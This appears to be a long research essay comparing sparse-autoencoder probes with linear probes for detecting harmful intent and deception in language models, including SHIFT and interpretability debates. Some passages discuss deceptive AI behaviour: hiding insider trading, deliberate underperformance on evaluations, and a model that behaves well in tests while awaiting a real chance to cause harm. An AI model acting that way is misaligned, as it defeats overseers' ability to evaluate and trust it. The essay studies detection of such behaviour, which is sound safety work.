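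They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by the weight the probe implicitly gives each one, |w·d_i|, where d_i is the latent's decoder direction. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in each latent affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, although that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of latents from the activation and let the model answer. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random latents changed about 1%. The probe's score, however, shifted most when they removed the latents that ranked high only for the probe. Much of what the probe read was thus information the model had but hardly used for this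 answer.

The probe's direction did matter to the model, though, since removing all of it changed 18% of the answers. Only 16 latents were needed to change nearly as many when the selection also accounted for how strongly each latent fires. The changes did not make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents seem to push the model towards answering "True", which is narrower than a mechanism for deception.

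The choice of regularisation can also determine which concepts a linear probe appears to use. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the same task with penalties of different strengths. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the probe with no penalty and the one with the strongest penalty shared only about four of their 30 latents with the largest implied weights. There may therefore be no single set of concepts that a linear probe finds for a task, even among probes that all fit the training data well.

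This evidence comes from one model, one SAE and one task about truth, so harmful intent could behave differently. Zhao and colleagues found that shifting activations along a harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether an instruction could cause harm, so the model uses at least some of that information. To test DeepMind's probe in a similar way, researchers could remove its direction from the activations, ask the model whether each request is harmful, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. If the answers hardly changed, the model would not be relying mainly on that direction to judge harm, though the probe could still be an excellent detector.

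## Is the comparison a test of interpretability at all?

After DeepMind published its result, several researchers disputed what the experiment had tested. Nanda discussed it on X with Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, and Sam Marks, who has worked on auditing models for hidden goals. Marks copied the exchange into the comments on the DeepMind post, where other readers also raised objections. He also described a fair version of the experiment, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use.

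### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Nanda told McGrath that the early hopes for SAEs were very ambitious, namely that they would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them cleanly, and ideally break activations down completely. He thought that an SAE that broke activations down cleanly and completely should have done better at detecting harmful intent, so he took the result as evidence that current SAEs do not do this.

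Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the linear probes. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is. Marks considered it worth testing but found the arguments for it fairly weak.

DeepMind's prediction assumed that the SAE had learned the right concepts and that classifiers using few concepts generalise better. The more plausible the assumption about classifiers looked beforehand, the more the failed prediction should count against the SAE. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident that the SAE learned the right concepts, treats the two assumptions as independent, and gives the SAE probe a 90% chance of winning if both hold and a 20% chance otherwise. The SAE probe's defeat should lower the researcher's confidence in the SAE to about 18%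 if they were 90% confident in the assumption about classifiers, but only to about 45% if they were 20% confident in it.

The example of the latents T and S supports Marks's doubts about the assumption, because the 1-sparse probe selected the formatting cue even though both latents worked exactly as intended.

Nanda answered that if usefulness is the reason to build SAEs, then SAEs should work on tasks that people care about, and detecting harmful intent is one. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on why the SAE probe lost. But the comparison covers only one task, and Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, because it isn't yet clear which tasks suit SAEs.

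Nanda also argued that a large gap, unlike a near miss, suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens this inference for sparse probes, which can lose by a lot even when the right latent is available. The objection doesn't apply to the probes that DeepMind trained on the SAE's reconstructions, because those probes had no limit on the number of latents. If an SAE reconstructed every activation exactly, a probe trained on the reconstructions would be identical to the ordinary linear probe. DeepMind's reconstruction probes did worse than the linear probe out of distribution, which could not have happened with exact reconstructions. The experiment does provide some evidence about SAEs, but mainly through the reconstruction probes rather than the sparse probes that the team's prediction was about.

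### Is a linear probe an interpretability method?

Marks also argued that when SAEs lose to a linear probe, the result counts against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. A linear probe reads the model's internal activations, but if it is used only to flag harmful intent, nobody has to understand what its weights represent. The probe is therefore an ordinary machine-learning baseline by this definition, and its success suggests the task didn't need interpretability.

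In the exchange with Nanda, Marks sorted several kinds of bad news for SAEs by what they count against.

| Finding | Counts mostly against |
|---|---|
| SAEs reconstruct activations poorly, or their latents are not crisp | SAEs |
| An obvious baseline that involves no interpretability beats SAEs | Interpretability in general |
| Semantic search of the training data does well in a game where auditors look for a model's hidden goal | Interpretability in general |
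| Linear probes also reveal spurious correlations in a dataset | SAEs, because another interpretability method can do the same job |

Linear probes appear on both sides of this table because the classification depends on how people use them. Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with SAE probes by score alone, which involves no human understanding. They also used logistic regression in a way that does involve human understanding, by reading the tokens on which it scored highest, and discovered that it was relying on punctuation.

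By the same standard, DeepMind's sparse probes weren't interpretability either. An automatic rule chose the latents and a regression set their weights, so the scores would have been the same if nobody had read what any latent responds to. Marks's conclusion therefore seems too strong. Comparing two classifiers that don't use human understanding can show that SAE latents are worse inputs for an automatic classifier, but it provides little evidence of how useful that understanding would have been. People used their understanding of the latents only to clean the data, where it helped.

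Conmy agreed with most of what Marks wrote and reported having lowered expectations for interpretability in general, not just for SAEs, since the first experiments.

Marks's later post also explains why interpretability was unlikely to show an advantage in detecting harmful intent. If researchers can observe a problem in a model's inputs and outputs, and can collect data on it, Marks expects ordinary training to beat interpretability. This covers most work on building accurate classifiers. Interpretability has a better chance when something prevents researchers from collecting the right data. For example, if every chest X-ray that shows pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart, and fixing the data could mean moving sick patients between them. Data on harmful intent is usually much easier to fix. DeepMind's team,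 for example, reformatted its prompts and wrote harmless versions of harmful requests.

Barez, Haklay and colleagues define success by results rather than method. They argue that researchers should evaluate interpretability by whether its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. By this standard, detecting harmful intent is a legitimate test, and DeepMind's SAEs had one success when the question-mark latent led the team to change its dataset, even though the SAE probes then did worse than the linear probes.

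### Finding what nobody thought to look for

McGrath was less interested in classifiers. He prefers the term "interpreter models" to "SAEs" because he cares about the goal rather than the method. He values unsupervised learning as "the only way to actually learn something new". A linear probe needs labels, so someone must have the concept in mind before training the probe.

Nanda agreed that finding unknown concepts remained promising, but called it a weaker claim than the ones his team had tested. The two don't really disagree about the experiment, which provides little evidence about discovery because harmful intent was a known concept from the start. They disagree more about whether discovery would be enough to justify the field's investment, and Nanda said he could see good arguments either way.

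Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, develop McGrath's argument into a general account of where SAEs work. SAEs have done badly at tasks where a person specifies the concept in advance, such as probing and steering, and well at tasks where the goal is to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask which concepts predict clicks on news headlines, or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers. The answer can be a familiar concept, such as surprise, as long as the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was relevant. Many other methods work well for known concepts, but few of them can produce a list of candidate concepts.

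The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones is useful but not a strict rule. Goodfire's filter for personal information worked on known concepts, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such results are becoming more common. Discovery needs baselines as much as classification does, since simpler methods also found spurious correlations and did well in the auditing game.

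In a reply to Marks, a commenter who appears to be on the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms. In the commenter's view, SAEs can give a useful first impression of what is in a model or dataset, but they are unreliable, and once someone has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably do better. The commenter was unsure whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't need the model's activations. The comparison to clustering fits the example of the question-mark latent, which helped to clean the data before a linear probe gave the best results.

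The discovery argument has also influenced later work. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI compare a model before and after a fine-tuning run that made it misbehave. They start by selecting the latents whose activations changed most, so they don't have to guess in advance what the fine-tuning taught the model.

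OOD tests still matter for this kind of work because they can show whether a latent matches its description. The "living room" latent that did not respond to French would be as much a problem for someone exploring the model as for a classifier. Someone who trusted the description could conclude that the model represents living rooms the same way in every language, when the latent is evidence only about how it represents an English phrase.

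### The model's concept and the benchmark's

A reader of the DeepMind post raised a different problem. The model may have its own concept, which the reader calls "schmarmful intent", that differs slightly from harmful intent as the benchmark labels it. Even if an SAE learned this concept perfectly, a sparse probe that used it would draw the wrong boundary for the benchmark. A linear probe would do better because it fits the labels directly, whether or not the direction it finds is one of the model's own concepts.

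The effect on AUROC depends on the size of the mismatch. The reader suggests a correlation of 0.98 between the two concepts. If half the prompts are harmful and the disagreements go equally in both directions, the concepts agree on 99% of prompts. A perfect detector of the model's concept would then have an AUROC of 0.99 on the benchmark, 0.009 below DeepMind's linear probe. The correlation on the unfamiliar prompts would have to fall to 0.90 to bring the AUROC down to about 0.95.

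Some evidence suggests the mismatch is small, at least on plain prompts. Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, and their answers almost always matched the labels. DeepMind used a different model, though, and jailbroken prompts might produce more disagreement. The objection also doesn't explain why the reconstruction probe lost, because that probe could use any direction in the copied activations and did not have to rely on the model's own concepts.

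Even if the objection is correct, it only partly defends SAEs. A faithful SAE would still help predict the model's behaviour, but it would be the wrong tool for enforcing a company's definition of harm.

The reader proposed testing SAEs on the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. This would replace the benchmark's definition of harm with refusal, which models represent separately from harmfulness. Researchers could also train a linear probe on past refusals, and it might again outperform the SAEs for the same reasons.

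A more informative test would use only the prompts on which the model's verdict differs from the benchmark's label. Suppose there are 50 such prompts out of 1,000. If the SAE's best latent matches the model's verdict on most of those 50 while the linear probe matches the labels, the SAE has probably captured the model's concept and scored lower on the benchmark as a result. If the latent matches the model's verdict on only about half of them, this explanation becomes much less likely. The model's stated verdict is an imperfect guide to its internal concept, so researchers should ask for the verdict in several ways.

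### Letting people choose the features

Marks accepts one kind of OOD probing as a fair test of interpretability, in which people examine what the latents respond to and then allow or exclude some of them. This could let them choose T over S when the training labels favour S.

Marks and colleagues had already tried the excluding version. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces a method called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

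1. Train a classifier on a language model's activations, and estimate how much its accuracy on the training data depends on each SAE latent.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each important latent and decide whether the latent is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero inside the model.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still switched off.

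The test used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on a training set in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and it was impossible to tell from the labels that profession was the intended concept. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

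The language model was Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards. SHIFT found 67 important latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched profession and gender on the balanced test set. A classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50% of the time.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
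|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

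The original classifier had mostly learned to predict gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it was as accurate on profession as a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Choosing the latents by hand worked as well overall as an automatic method that used gender labels, and better on the worst group.

SAE latents also worked better than the model's own neurons. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so the researchers had to abandon the version of SHIFT that relied on people interpreting them. Removing 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels worked much less well than removing 55 latents.

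Supporters of SAEs had hoped for this result. A person who understood the latents fixed a classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar data, where a linear probe trained in the ordinary way failed badly.

### A baseline that deletes words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* later matched SHIFT with a much simpler method. It deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then trained an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. The probe identified the profession correctly for 93.7% of the balanced test set and 89.2% of the worst group, slightly above SHIFT with retraining.

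The choice of layer contributed to this result. Tim's probe used layer 1 of the model, while the original classifier used layer 4. Deleting the same words gave only 86.5% at layer 4, and someone with only the biased training data might not have known to prefer layer 1. But word deletion at either layer was far better than the original classifier, and it needed no SAE.

Tim also checked which latents SHIFT depended on. Ten of the 55 came from an SAE on the model's embeddings, which represent individual words before the model has processed any context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. So much of SHIFT's benefit came from latents that did little more than recognise gendered words.

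Marks accepted the criticism, saying that SHIFT had worked as intended but had not beaten the best simple method. Its success wasn't guaranteed, because the model might have kept enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn it. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks worries that SHIFT may be "fancy token deletion", a worry that will remain until someone finds a task where deleting words fails and SHIFT succeeds. Marks considers the result from the other 45 latents very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

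Reading latents can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, an advantage SHIFT keeps despite the word-deletion result. Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem and which words express it.

Better data is also an alternative to both methods. Marks distinguishes a "fair fight", in which every method has the same data, from an unrestricted contest, in which a rival could write or collect biographies of male nurses. Marks expects SHIFT to lose that contest. A commenter asked whether data would ever be restricted in practice, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put that effort into data instead.

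Marks's more convincing examples don't involve classifiers. One is a model that behaves well in every test because it is waiting for a real opportunity to cause harm. Researchers may be unable to build a test that the model mistakes for a real opportunity, in which case more data would not distinguish it from a well-behaved model. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases like this, where people need to oversee a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates the bad reasoning. He attributes only about 35% of the value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. If Marks is right, neither the Bias in Bios test nor a harmful-intent benchmark comes close to testing interpretability's most important use.

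### Choosing directions by their descriptions

Tim suggested trying SHIFT on a deception probe with Apollo Research's data, because such a probe has to rely on more than individual words. Tim wrote that success there would be conclusive proof that SAEs can be useful on practical tasks. Yoo and Skapars later ran a similar experiment on deception data from the same source, but they replaced SAE latents with principal components and human readers with a language model.

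For each of their 100 components, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to components that mainly tracked wording. No component got more than 6, so they kept the 19 that got a 6 in each of two runs and trained a new probe on those alone.

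The table compares this probe with an ordinary one and with a search that used labelled examples from the target domain to pick the best components. All three learned their weights from the role-playing data.

| Target | Ordinary probe | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

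Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the label-based search on insider trading but only 25% on underperformance. On a third target, where the model had to confirm that it hadn't used inside information, the ordinary probe already did well and most methods scored about the same.

Using fewer inputs doesn't fully explain the improvement. A probe on the 19 components with the highest variance did much worse on both targets in the table, and a probe on the 81 rejected components did worse on all three targets. The descriptions evidently contained useful information. One of the chosen components contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, a difference that could appear in many kinds of lie.

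But the ratings also missed useful components. The label-based search picked five components for more than one target, and the language model had given only three of them the top rating. It gave one of the others a 3 because that component seemed to be about medical leave and project updates. A description can be accurate for the training examples and still miss what makes a component useful on other data.

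The language model was told that the goal was to detect deception in other settings, but not what those settings were. This makes the test fairer than the pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which the model was told what the shift would be. But the training set had only 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses. Yoo and Skapars also did not test whether removing the chosen components from the model changes its behaviour.

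The result is encouraging for SAEs but also awkward, because principal components take far less compute and were interpretable enough to help. SAE latents might be easier to describe and so lead to better choices, but Yoo and Skapars didn't test a probe on them. They used an SAE only to show that higher-variance components align more closely with SAE directions, which was part of their reason for keeping the first 100 components.

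### Would it help with harmful intent?

None of these experiments concerned harmful intent. DeepMind's test would be a poor way to try the method, because its linear probe left almost no room for improvement. Harder splits, such as holding out HarmBench or testing on harmless prompts that sound harmful, leave more room.

The approach might also fail because too many latents carry the same cue. SHIFT could remove gender by switching off 55 latents in a tiny model, partly because biographies express gender through a few common words. Deleting dataset shortcuts from Fomin's SAE probe changed almost nothing, so a person would probably have to find nearly all the latents that reveal a dataset's style.

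Allowing a few latents is better than excluding a few when cues are redundant. If a probe may use only 20 latents that people have approved, it doesn't matter how many others track the dataset's style. But the probe will miss any kind of harm that the approved latents don't cover. An approved latent may also respond to a cue that its description doesn't mention.

A proper test would use training data with a strong false cue, such as harmful prompts all from one source and harmless ones all from another. People who hadn't seen the test prompts would then choose which features a probe could use, once from SAE latents and once from principal components. Their probes would have to beat an ordinary linear probe trained on prompts with the obvious formatting and wording cues removed. To be useful in practice, they would also have to beat a linear probe whose developers had spent the same number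 of hours writing better training prompts.
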